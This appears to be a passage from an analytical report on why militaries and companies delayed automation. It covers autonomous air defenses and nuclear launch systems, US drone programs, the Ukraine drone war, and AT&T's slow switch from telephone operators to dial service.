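Militaries have been much more willing to let machines fire in self-defense. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with weapons that can shoot down incoming rockets, missiles or mortar shells without a human deciding on each one. The crew sets the rules beforehand, including which threats to engage or ignore, and then supervises. The settings sometimes vary by direction and speed.

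The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, normally works under direct human control. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the operator can switch it to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a person can track. Aegis and Patriot have similar modes. The Phalanx has recently protected ships in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles from Yemen.

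The human error rate in the earlier formula explains most of this. A person facing a dozen missiles with seconds to react will fail to stop some of them, and each one that gets through may sink a ship. Even an imperfect machine is far better in that situation. On a quiet day with airliners overhead, the same machine offers little benefit and could shoot one down. A military that cared only about results would therefore buy the automatic mode and keep it off most of the time, which is what these militaries did.

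Other features also help make these weapons acceptable. They protect their own crews, aim mostly at objects rather than people, and have operators close enough to disable them by hand if the controls fail. Nearly all the accepted systems share all of these features, so we cannot tell from the record which ones led to their acceptance.

Human supervision may not be enough to prevent mistakes, as happened with the Patriot in 2003. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after mistaking it for a missile that homes in on radars, killing both crew members. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the computer's classification. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war, so two of their eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft.

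The Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that the system had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind, but in Iraq there were many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. The board called for better identification of friendly aircraft and for changes to the software, displays and training that would give operators more involvement and control. The Army kept the Patriot and its automatic mode, but the friendly-fire deaths were a reason to use that mode less freely.

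This looks like a sensible response to new evidence. The Patriot had passed the first test for defense against missiles but not for telling missiles from friendly aircraft in crowded airspace, and if anything, the Army had trusted it too much before 2003. Blame asymmetry may also have played a part, since an officer who switches a battery to automatic could expect hard questions after another such accident, but the public record doesn't include the disciplinary files that would show this. The rules on when crews may use automatic modes are mostly classified, so we can't tell how much of the caution since 2003 has been excessive.

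### Nuclear launch

No other state is known to have come as close to automatic nuclear retaliation as the Soviet Union, whose Perimeter system went on duty in 1985. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders first had to activate the system in a crisis. It then monitored for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for loss of communications with the military high command. If it detected both, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

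Hoffman writes that Soviet officials considered but rejected a version with no officers in the bunker. Perimeter was therefore automatic up to the last step, which was left to officers whose only information about events outside might have come from the system itself. Its defenders argued that it made nuclear war less likely, because leaders who were sure of being avenged could wait when they received an uncertain warning.

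They had good reason to want that time. On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported five incoming American missiles with the highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, found it odd that the United States would attack with only five, and ground radars detected nothing. Scharre writes that Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and then told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Oko had mistaken sunlight reflected from cloud tops for missile launches. Perimeter looked for explosions rather than launches, so it would not have made this mistake, but the episode shows that a warning system can report an attack with high confidence and be wrong.

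A fully automatic launch system could not pass the first test, because nobody can try one under realistic conditions, and a single error might kill millions of people. That alone made it reasonable to reject. Nuclear launch differs from the other cases because the later promises of human control do not depend on how well the machine works. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people and not AI should control the decision to use them. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a US Senate committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would go further and make it illegal to use AI for a decision to launch.

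Rules like these would apply even to a machine with a perfect record, so doctrine and norms would be what limited its use. But no such machine exists, and nobody has had to choose between the rule and a large military advantage. Outsiders cannot inspect launch procedures to see whether governments keep these promises, and most of what they know about Perimeter comes from a few Soviet veterans. The promises also cover less than they may seem to. For example, the Senate committee's bill does not ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, though a separate bill would.

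### What Directive 3000.09 requires

For other weapons, US policy makes permission depend on evidence. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but does not contain the words "human in the loop". An officer who decides to launch a weapon in a particular area, knowing how it will behave there, may exercise enough judgment even if the weapon then picks its own target.

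The two rounds of senior review apply to autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories. Before formal development, the reviewers check that the design limits attacks to the time and area the commander intends, that it accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target, and that realistic tests are planned. Before fielding, they need results from those tests, trained operators, a way to monitor problems, proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and a legal review. The directive does not demand perfection, and its definition of failure states that minimizing the risk of unintended attacks does not mean "never engaging targets."

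The exemptions cover the kinds of uses that militaries had already accepted. A supervised weapon needs no senior review if it defends a base or a crewed vehicle against a sudden or overwhelming attack and fires only at objects. The 2023 text also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. A commander who wants to use an exempt weapon in another way needs the senior officials' approval first.

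The anti-ship Tomahawk would have struggled to pass such a review, because it might have hit merchant ships. But the Navy had retired the missile 18 years before the first version of the directive appeared, so the directive cannot be the reason officers left it unused. The Pentagon had also dropped LOCAAS by then. Officers and officials were cautious in both cases without the rule, which suggests that the directive largely formalized caution that already existed.

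Horowitz thinks that misunderstandings of the directive have held back autonomy more than its contents have. He worked in the office that rewrote it, and reports that before the revision many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. Senior leaders still sometimes speak of a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. If program managers avoid proposing a weapon because they think it is forbidden, doctrine is holding it back even though the written rule allows it. This is the best evidence that doctrine has held back any of the conventional weapons covered here, but it is one insider's testimony. Horowitz names no program that the misunderstanding stopped, and he has an interest in defending a text that his office wrote.

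The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing how many weapons it has reviewed, how many it has approved, and how long the reviews took, but it has not. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions that got little answer, and in June 2026 the outlet still called the department "largely unforthcoming". Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell a weapon that failed its review from one that nobody proposed.

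The directive may soon change. The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it and then review it every year, according to CSIS. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week later, worried that a hurried revision would limit testing. The 90-day deadline for the update passed in early September, but as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Congress may limit what the Pentagon can change. The Senate committee's bill would write the existing reviews into law, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang considers it uncertain whether the Senate language will become law.

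Even if the rules don't change, the evidence they require may become harder to produce. The Senate bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office check whether these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a federal audit that found that the division that helps teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts. Shortages like these could delay good weapons, or lead to the use of bad ones if leaders decide not to wait for the tests.

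In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of unmanned systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is supposed to be partly operational by October 1, 2027. If the Pentagon then fields weapons that it had already tested but not fielded, that will be good evidence that doctrine was an obstacle. Fielding new weapons with better sensors would be much weaker evidence, since commanders might have accepted those under the old rules too.

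## Comparative studies of cancelled and delayed unmanned aircraft

In 2006 the US Air Force pulled out of the Joint Unmanned Combat Air System (J-UCAS), a program to develop a jet-powered drone that could bomb air defenses. Its prototype had flown 64 times. In July 2013 a Navy prototype, the X-47B, landed by itself on an aircraft carrier, but the Navy later decided that its carrier drone would be a tanker to refuel crewed jets. One explanation is that pilots dominated aviation in both services and did not want machines to replace them. Another is that the drones were unreliable, expensive or unnecessary.

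A single cancellation rarely shows whether pilots' culture was decisive, because officers who dislike a drone can usually find something wrong with it. Comparing several programs is more informative. If culture was decisive, we would expect the services to have dropped the drones that threatened pilots' jobs and kept those that didn't.

### The case for blaming pilots

The J-UCAS prototype, Boeing's X-45A, first flew in May 2002. Boeing designed it to taxi, take off and land by itself. Grant reports that in October 2004 the company won a $767 million contract for three larger aircraft that could carry 4,500 pounds of bombs and strike targets more than 1,200 miles away. The Air Force canceled that contract before any of them flew.

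The X-45's operators had no stick or rudder pedals. They programmed its missions on the ground, which left a trained pilot little to do. Boeing representatives complained at the time of "operator resistance" to greater autonomy. The Air Force's 2004 posture statement, an annual account of its plans, had very little about drones and presented the F-22 and F-35 fighters as central. When a 2006 Pentagon review called for a new long-range bomber, the Air Force readily turned to that instead. Grant thinks bombers and fighters fitted the Air Force's idea of its purpose.

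Carrier pilots had their own reason to dislike drones. They receive grades for their landings, and their standing depends partly on those grades, so an aircraft that could land itself made a prized skill less special. The Navy officers Grant interviewed largely agreed that a bias toward crewed aircraft had influenced the service's decisions. The Navy planned to follow the X-47B with a drone called UCLASS, but its supporters could not agree whether it should mainly gather intelligence or attack targets. The Navy eventually abandoned UCLASS and chose the MQ-25 Stingray, a tanker that uses much of the same technology, while crewed aircraft still do the fighting.

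The tanker's slow progress is a problem for this account. The Navy ordered the first three production aircraft only in September 2026, under a $562 million contract (Seapower Magazine, *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray*, 2026), and aims to bring the tanker into the fleet in 2029 (Naval News, *U.S. Navy and Boeing Ink First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray*, 2026). Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reports that the MQ-25 had still not been to sea on a carrier in November. Even if the Navy meets its target, the tanker will arrive 16 years after the X-47B's first carrier landing. Pilots had little reason to oppose a drone that brings them fuel, so much of that delay probably came from engineering, budgets and procurement.

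### What the X-45 could do

The X-45 was further from being a usable weapon than its test flights suggest. In 2003 Boeing's program manager said it was still in an "adolescent phase". According to Grant, the manager rated its autonomy at one or two on a ten-point scale, though he thought it could quickly reach four or five. He also listed bad weather, short missions and vulnerability to enemy fire among its problems.

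The Air Force then made the engineering harder by demanding more capabilities sooner. By 2002 it had added requirements for longer range, electronic attack and the ability to strike air defenses that appeared unexpectedly, and had moved delivery up from 2011 to 2007. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had considered all 15 key technologies low risk under the original plan. After the changes, it rated two as low risk, twelve as medium and one as high. If Air Force leaders had simply wanted to keep drones out, they probably would not have tried to get this one four years early.

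The need for the drone was also unclear. The GAO had concluded in 1996 that potential enemies' air defenses did not seriously threaten American air power, and the 2006 Pentagon review treated advanced defenses as a problem for around 2025. By 2005 General John Jumper, the Air Force's chief of staff and an early supporter of the X-45, was questioning its purpose. The Air Force was trying to pay for the F-22, the F-35 and new tankers at the same time. On these facts, the X-45 was not yet good enough for the whole task, and its benefits did not clearly exceed its cost.

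Grant considers it plausible that the Air Force left J-UCAS to continue the work in secret. The Air Force has since acknowledged two stealthy drones, the RQ-170 and RQ-180, but has disclosed little about them. If either grew out of J-UCAS, the most famous rejection of a combat drone was partly a move to a classified program.

### Four decades of secret drones

Secrecy also distorted the earlier history. Ehrhard (2010), in *Air Force UAVs*, used declassified documents and interviews to trace the service's drones from about 1960 to 2000. He found that intelligence agencies supplied more than 40% of American drone funding in that period, twice as much as the next largest source. Much of the money passed through the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), whose name was classified until 1992. The Air Force helped develop all the major intelligence drones and flew them. Counting that work, Ehrhard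 estimated that the Air Force contributed to more than 60% of the period's drone programs.

Only one Air Force drone, the Lightning Bug, became operational in the first three decades. It was a small reconnaissance jet that flew thousands of missions over Southeast Asia. In December 1972 the Air Force depended on it almost entirely for photographs of bomb damage, because the weather was too bad for other methods.

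Ehrhard attributes the other failures mainly to strong competition. Satellites improved until they had largely taken over strategic reconnaissance, while crewed aircraft and long-range missiles could do much of the remaining work. Drones also lacked a cheap and reliable way to determine their exact position. International air traffic rules and arms control agreements hindered some designs, and Congress cut others.

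He thinks the NRO's funding also did harm. It paid for risky experiments that the Air Force might not have funded itself, but it also meant that the service never had to build its own support for drones. No group stretching from the flight line to the chief of staff had a stake in them. His explanation is organizational and doesn't rely on pilots' hostility, since a machine can go unused simply because nobody's career depends on it.

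The Lightning Bug drones flew 100 missions in one month around the bombing of Hanoi in December 1972, yet by 1980 the Air Force had no drones of this type left. In *Lightning in a Bottle*, Whitmore (2017) blames culture, attributing the change to a shift in power from Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and the drones, to Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighters. Ehrhard concluded that the same rivalry had encouraged the development of new drones during the 1970s. Both may be right, since a command can build prototypes to compete with a rival and lose interest after it has won. But after the war, the Air Force also no longer needed the Lightning Bug to take daily photographs of a heavily defended city in bad weather, so its usefulness in 1972 doesn't show that it was worth keeping in 1980.

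Robert Gates, a former CIA director and later defense secretary, said in 2008 that the Air Force had refused in 1992 to help the CIA pay for an aircraft without a pilot. The story is often repeated as an example of pilots' resistance, but the preface to Ehrhard's study gives another possible reason for the refusal. At that time the Air Force and the NRO were winding down a huge stealth drone program whose costs had grown until Congress cut it, so the Air Force could have had financial reasons to refuse.

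Ehrhard and Grant both had close ties to the Air Force. Ehrhard was a retired colonel who was advising its chief of staff when his study came out, and the Air Force Association had founded the institute that published it. Grant was a serving lieutenant colonel. Both gave pilots' culture a smaller role than the popular account does, which suited the Air Force. However, Whitmore was also an Air Force officer, had flown drones, and reached a conclusion less flattering to the service. Other historians can check the records behind Ehrhard's account of the funding, but they have to rely more on his word that most of the drones failed to prove their usefulness.

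### Ten programs from 1991 to 2015

Grant chose five Air Force and five Navy programs that had reached serious demonstration and might have gone into service. He left out very small drones, purely experimental aircraft, and secret programs whose records he could not expect to get. He then scored each drone as high, medium or low on autonomy, flight performance, mission, technical sophistication and payload, and used his judgment to average the scores.

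He also distinguished weak adoption, in which a service uses a drone without changing its core mission or identity, from strong adoption. In strong adoption, the drone becomes part of a main fighting branch, changes how the service organizes its people, and often replaces older equipment.

| Overall score | Air Force | Navy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | DarkStar, X-45 | X-47, UCLASS | None adopted |
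| Medium | Global Hawk, Reaper | Fire Scout, Triton | Adopted, the Reaper strongly and the Global Hawk weakly |
| Low | Predator | Pioneer | Adopted, the Pioneer weakly |

Grant found that every drone a service adopted filled a gap in the service's capabilities, used mature technology and had steady funding. When a program's funding disappeared or fell sharply for more than a year, its requirements also changed. Culture had less effect on whether a service adopted a drone than on how fully it did so. For example, acceptance rose when respected mid-ranking officers began to command drone units. Grant also found that Air Force pilots were less firmly opposed to drones than Navy pilots, contrary to their reputations.

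DarkStar and the Reaper are the most useful pair for testing the culture argument, because a simple rule that pilots reject whatever competes with them gets both cases wrong. DarkStar was an unarmed stealth reconnaissance drone, so it did not threaten fighter pilots. The Air Force program still ended in January 1999, after flight-control problems and a rise in the price per aircraft to $13.7 million, against a goal of $10 million. The Reaper attacks targets, a job that pilots value highly, yet the Air Force embraced it.

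A subtler version of the argument is that pilots may accept drones that still need pilots. This fits the cases better, since DarkStar and the X-45 took their instructions from a keyboard, while Predator and Reaper crews fly with a stick and rudder. The Global Hawk is harder to explain because it was designed to share DarkStar's ground station, yet the Air Force adopted it. The adoption was weak, however, which fits Grant's view that culture affects the strength of adoption. But the drones without a stick were also mostly the more ambitious and less mature ones, and ten cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

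Grant's preferred explanation also has weaknesses. His utility hypothesis originally required an outside threat, but after looking at the cases he widened it to include any gap or problem. Almost every purchase fills some gap, so the wider version is much harder to contradict. Steady funding also depends partly on what a service wants, because the services draw up their own budget requests. Grant thinks Air Force culture led the service to invest little in advanced drones, so some of the effect he attributes to funding may be due to culture.

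He began by asking why the services lacked the most capable drones "despite abundant material resources, mature technology, and operational need." Perhaps his most useful finding is that some of the technology was less mature than he had first assumed, which makes the shortage less puzzling. A program's outcome can also change after a study ends. Steckler reports that in 2024 the Navy decided to retire its newer Fire Scout helicopters, which it had cleared for operations only five years earlier.

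### Beliefs and the people who promote them

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, two scholars of international security, put more weight on ideas in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, their 2025 book about the origins of the American drone arsenal. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, they argue that the beliefs that mattered most were that new technology was about to revolutionize war and that the United States had to reduce its casualties. Wars and other shocks gave supporters of particular machines, whom the book calls policy entrepreneurs, a chance to use these beliefs to win funding for them. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades, promoted the idea of a technological revolution and cultivated junior officials who later rose to senior posts.

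This could explain why the services bought some kinds of drone and not others. According to the book, the wars after September 11, 2001 favored precise drones that kept Americans out of danger, at the expense of missiles and mines better suited to fighting a major power. In his review of the book, the political scientist Wes Hutto finds the causes ambiguous. The entrepreneurs seem to succeed only when events favor them, so it is hard to tell how much difference they made. To find out, a historian would need cases in which two similar machines appeared at the same time and only one had a skilled entrepreneur behind it.

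Rhodes, reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for the Australian Army, reports that the book found service culture to be a greater barrier than arguments about capability alone. But he thinks it should have looked more closely at what commanders needed. The Predator was not advanced, but it could watch a place for longer than a crewed aircraft could, which the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan required. In another cultural explanation, described in Hutto's review, the Air Force bought so many drones because it felt insecure as an independent service and wanted the missions. Culture is therefore used to explain both refusing drones and seeking them out. Unless the book's account predicts which of these will happen, it has the same weakness as other cultural explanations, which is that it can fit either outcome.

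### A drone that crews left behind

Steckler lists eight barriers to autonomous drones in the US military: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. This list is broader than the barriers considered here, because technical problems mean that the capability isn't available, and a shortage of factories can stop a military from buying a drone that everyone wants. Steckler does not measure how much delay each barrier causes.

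Political pressure can keep automation in service. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk and spend the money on a drone better able to survive electronic attack, but congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it.

The Army's pairing of Apache helicopters with Shadow drones shows that a machine useful to one group can be useless to another. Infantry brigades used the Shadow for surveillance and considered it a "valued asset", according to a former operator. Aviation units found it "just a liability" because it took a long time to launch, could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle, and gave already busy helicopter crews extra work. The crews who left their Shadows behind on deployments had better surveillance aircraft available, so their decision was sensible.

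Task Force ODIN, the successful experiment in Iraq in 2006, combined several types of drone, some of them armed, changed its equipment often, and assigned aircraft according to the mission. The Army later kept the idea of pairing but chose a single aging drone, partly because it was familiar and already compatible with the Apache. The Army continued the program until 2025, spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and published papers praising the pairing even after announcing that it would end. Steckler, whose own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the program, blames a culture that rewards persistence and reports of success.

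This is better evidence of a cultural problem than the cancellation of the X-45. Commanders accepted drones but continued to support a poor arrangement because it kept helicopters at the center, while the people who had to operate it stopped using it. Statistics on how many drones the Army had fielded would not have shown this.

### Replicator and LUCAS

The Replicator Initiative's failure to deliver thousands of drones on time had several causes, and some had little to do with whether anyone wanted the drones. Steckler reports that most of the drones it did deliver were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Uniformed officers on the selection committee may have lacked technical expertise. After they chose the Switchblade, one office managed the aircraft while another managed its warhead. Replicator also came with no new doctrine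 on how units should use the drones.

LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone, reached combat much faster. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in the war against Iran less than a year later. The company had copied the design from Iran's Shahed, so the Pentagon had already seen that a weapon of this kind worked. The Pentagon bought the drone through a program created in 2022 to speed up purchases.

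Replicator and LUCAS took place in the same military, under the same directive on autonomous weapons and within about three years of each other, so general hostility to drones can't explain why LUCAS went so much faster. The purchasing route, the simplicity of the design and the demands of an actual war are more plausible explanations. But the comparison is uneven, because Replicator was trying to supply several services with thousands of drones, and LUCAS is a single success with an uncertain production capacity. LUCAS is also weak evidence about trust in machines that choose their own targets, since the Shahed it copies normally flies to coordinates entered before launch.

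### What war removes

Ukraine has removed many of the obstacles that slow the American military. Testing and approving an unmanned system there took one to two years before 2022 and now sometimes takes two weeks. When Steckler asked a soldier about the risk that a new drone would fail, the soldier answered, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Senior officers doubted drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, as they had earlier doubted small piloted drones, but demand from the front overcame their doubts both times.

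Ukrainians have adopted automation where it clearly helps. A 2025 CSIS report that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for about $300. A $500 drone that reaches its target 15% of the time costs about $3,300 per arrival. If the module raised that rate to 75%, the cost per arrival would fall to about $1,070, including the module. These figures are only illustrative, because the module may not perform as well as the systems CSIS studied, and a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it. Steckler notes that precision remains low.

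Most drones are far from autonomous, and every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot. With the usual form of automation, if jamming cuts the radio link, the drone can continue toward a target that a person has already selected. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. One analyst estimated that at least 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill.

Ukraine urgently needs soldiers, its enemy jams its radio links, and its commanders will try almost anything, yet it has not adopted full autonomy. This suggests that bureaucracy and pilots' pride are not the main obstacles. The remaining obstacles are mostly technical. Small drones cannot carry the computers and sensors that good perception requires, and the enemy uses decoys and smoke to confuse them. Fiber-optic cable is also a strong alternative to autonomy, since it defeats jamming while leaving the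 pilot in charge. Ehrhard describes satellites competing with reconnaissance drones in a similar way.

Less desperate wars remove fewer of the obstacles to adopting new equipment. American troops in Iraq urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, but delays lasted for years and led to hundreds of deaths. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces off Yemen, one warship's captain postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat, a defense official told Steckler. That caution is understandable, because a crew under fire has little time to learn a new system, and this crew lacked the doctrine and training to rely on the update. Although war makes a good machine more valuable, it can also make learning to use it more dangerous.

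Steckler expects an all-out war with China to remove American political and bureaucratic obstacles first and cultural ones somewhat later. Shortages of batteries, rare earths and cheap chips would last longer, because factories take time to build even when the government orders them. This is a forecast, but Ukraine's experience supports at least the distinction between rules that leaders can waive and problems that engineers still have to solve.

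### American combat drones in late 2026

The US Air Force is again buying armed jet drones, 20 years after it left J-UCAS. The new drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The service cleared the first ones for production in June, according to *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Scanlon, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that Anduril's Fury fired a missile at a digital target in a July test, and that General Atomics' Vengeance did the same in November.

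In June the Air Force's goal was to buy more than 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by the end of the decade. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, as well as 500 new drones to succeed the Reaper. The Pentagon has asked for nearly $1 billion to start buying the combat aircraft in the 2027 fiscal year, plus $150 million for advance purchases. The aircraft are still being planned and tested rather than routinely used, and J-UCAS also had ambitious plans. But they now have production contracts, a stage the X-45 never reached.

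How useful the aircraft were explains this history better than a pilots' veto does. The X-45's technology was immature, and no enemy made the aircraft urgent. Since then autonomy has improved, and the air defenses that the 2006 review expected around 2025 have become a concern in any war with China. The services also bought the Reaper even though it competed with pilots, and canceled DarkStar, which didn't. Organizational obstacles still matter, as Replicator's troubles show, but they slowed purchases that leaders had already decided to make.

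Pilots' culture may still explain which roles drones are given. The Navy's new carrier drone refuels crewed jets, the Air Force's new combat drones accompany them, and the Army spent a decade making the Shadow an assistant to the Apache. In each case the drone got a role that kept the pilot in charge. But refueling and escort may also be easier to automate than independent attack, so the pattern doesn't prove that culture is the cause. Culture would be much harder to dismiss if the new combat drones performed as well alone as beside a fighter, at no higher cost or risk, and the Air Force still refused to send them out alone.

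## Company records on telephone exchanges and elevators

Telephone companies and landlords paid people to connect calls and operate elevators for decades after inventors had built machines that could do these jobs, even though they could calculate how much the machines would save them in wages. The telephone delay is much better documented. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) reconstructed it from census data, newspapers and the archives of AT&T, the company that dominated American telephone service for most of the 20th century.

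### Ninety years of telephone operators

The first telephones had no dial. A caller lifted the handset and gave the number to an operator, nearly always a young woman, who plugged a cord into a switchboard to join the two lines. In March 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that could do this work, known as call switching. AT&T connected its first dial telephones 30 years later, in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price 2019) dates the first fully automated office in AT&T's Bell System to December 1921. Dial service reached 32% of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, did not close until June 1978.

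AT&T had none of the common reasons for not adopting a machine: being too small to spread its cost, being unable to raise the money, knowing too little about it, or fearing that the supplier would exploit the company later. It was the largest employer in the United States by the 1920s, and more than half of its workers were operators. It could raise capital easily, and its subsidiary Western Electric made its equipment. In 1904 its engineers studied automatic Strowger exchanges that other companies were running in Dayton, Grand Rapids and several other cities. From 1907 they ran laboratory tests, field studies and cost comparisons almost continuously.

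AT&T also had a strong motive to automate. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, and in big cities a call might pass through two or three operators. A company memo of 1930 warned that, if growth continued, AT&T would soon need most of the young women in American cities. (It had made the shortage worse by hiring only women who met narrow criteria.)

But for many years AT&T had good reason to keep its operators. Its engineers' trials in the early 1900s "did not permit any material savings or better service than manual," according to a company history that Feigenbaum and Gross quote. The machines took about another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy. In 1917 headquarters began advising its regional companies to automate in large cities with several exchanges, and the Norfolk installation followed two years later. By the first of the three tests,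 then, the capability was not available for AT&T's most important markets during most of the first 30 years.

### Everything else the operator did

Besides connecting calls, operators timed them and wrote the tickets the company used for billing. They helped callers who did not know a number or had reached the wrong one, and Price notes that they summoned the police or a doctor in an emergency. Before a machine could take over, the company had to find another way to do each of these jobs.

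Much of the equipment also depended on a person listening to the caller. In a large city, a telephone number was an exchange name and four digits, and callers had no way to dial the name. AT&T put letters beside the digits on the dial so that callers could enter the start of the name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without this change.

Every subscriber needed a new telephone and directory, and had to learn to dial. The Bell companies taught people through newspapers, radio, movie previews and demonstrations. Some customers were annoyed at having to do the operator's work. At the exchange, the company rewired the building or put up a new one, hired maintenance staff, and kept temporary operators until the changeover. It also needed equipment to pass calls between manual and dial exchanges. Because automation replaced wages with capital costs, accountants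 had to recalculate the cost of a call, and regulators had to approve any change in rates.

Feigenbaum and Gross think switching was hard to automate more because it was connected to other parts of the business than because operators also did billing and other work. The companies gave those other tasks to other employees without much trouble. The archival evidence clearly shows that AT&T changed all these parts of its business, but not how many years the changes took, because engineers were improving the machine at the same time.

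### A model of the integral task

Feigenbaum and Gross call a task integral if it interacts with all the others. They use a simple model to explain how such a task can keep a firm from automating.

Suppose a firm has n activities, such as billing and directory service. Each involves one task of its own plus the integral task, which all the activities share and which for AT&T was switching. An activity costs 1 before any savings. Automating either task saves α/2. Doing both tasks by the same method, whether by hand or by machine, saves another β, because matching methods work better together. Automating a task has a one-time cost of θ.

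An activity therefore costs 1 − β if people do both tasks. Automating only the switching changes this to 1 − α/2, so if the match is worth more (β) than the machine saves (α/2), the firm would lose money even if the machine were free. Automating everything reduces the cost to 1 − α − β, which always saves α per activity, but the firm then has to pay θ for all n + 1 tasks.

The table uses invented figures: α = 0.3, β = 0.2, n = 4 activities, and a one-time cost of $48,000 per task. In the model, more activities make production more complex, so a unit of output costs n² times the figure for one activity, or 16 times as much here.

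| What the firm automates | Cost per activity | Cost per unit | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | $12.80 | $0 |
| Switching only | 0.85 | $13.60 | $48,000 |
| Everything | 0.50 | $8.00 | $240,000 |

Automating everything saves $4.80 per unit, so a firm has to sell 50,000 units to recover the $240,000 cost. (In the full model, the firm can cut its price to sell more, so a somewhat smaller market would be enough.) A firm selling 30,000 units at a fixed price would stay manual. If θ fell by half, the firm would need to sell only 25,000 units and would automate everything at once. Market growth could have the same effect.

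The model makes the argument precise, but it cannot prove that this happened at AT&T. Even with β at zero, a firm would stay manual if the machine saved too little to cover its cost, and Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate β. Their evidence for interdependence comes mainly from the archives.

### What happened when a town changed to dial

They also looked for changes in the telephone workforce by matching the dates when towns switched to dial with individual census records from 1910 to 1940. They found the dates by reviewing more than 26,000 newspaper pages and adding a company list of large cities. The main sample covers 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial by the 1940 census. Most cities of this size switched all at once.

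They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in employment in cities that adopted dial with the change over the same period in cities that had not yet adopted it. They allowed for different trends across states and city sizes. The method assumes that, after these adjustments, employment in both groups would have followed the same trend without dial.

The number of operators fell by 0.443 log points, or about 36%, although Feigenbaum and Gross describe the drop as nearly 50%. AT&T's engineers had expected automation to cut the need for operators by 70–80%. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls. Their average age rose by about a year and a half. Employment of clerks rose by about 10% and of electrical engineers by about 14%, while the number of electricians fell by about 10%. The number of workers per manager, which averaged 22 across the sample,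 fell by 13.

These results are better evidence of what automation did to the workforce than of what had delayed it. Any machine that replaced operators would probably have needed more technical staff, even if switching had nothing to do with billing or directories. The extra clerks tell us more about the delay, since they may have taken over work that operators had done. But the census was taken only every ten years, so it cannot show whether exchanges reorganized before the changeover, as the theory requires, or afterward.

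### Why independent companies went first

Strowger offered his automatic telephone switch to the Bell System, which did not reply. The first commercial exchange to use it opened in La Porte, Indiana, in November 1892. After Bell's original patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market, and some adopted automatic switching long before AT&T did.

Price gives several reasons. The independents worked mostly in small towns and rural areas, while Bell concentrated on big cities. Automatic equipment of the time became more expensive per customer as a network grew, so it suited small networks. It also let rural companies offer service at night, when there were few calls, without paying an operator. The independents advertised that nobody would overhear a call or connect it to the wrong person. Bell sold personal service instead. Its operators knew their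 regular customers by name, took messages and made wake-up calls, and its managers thought that dialing pushed work onto the customer.

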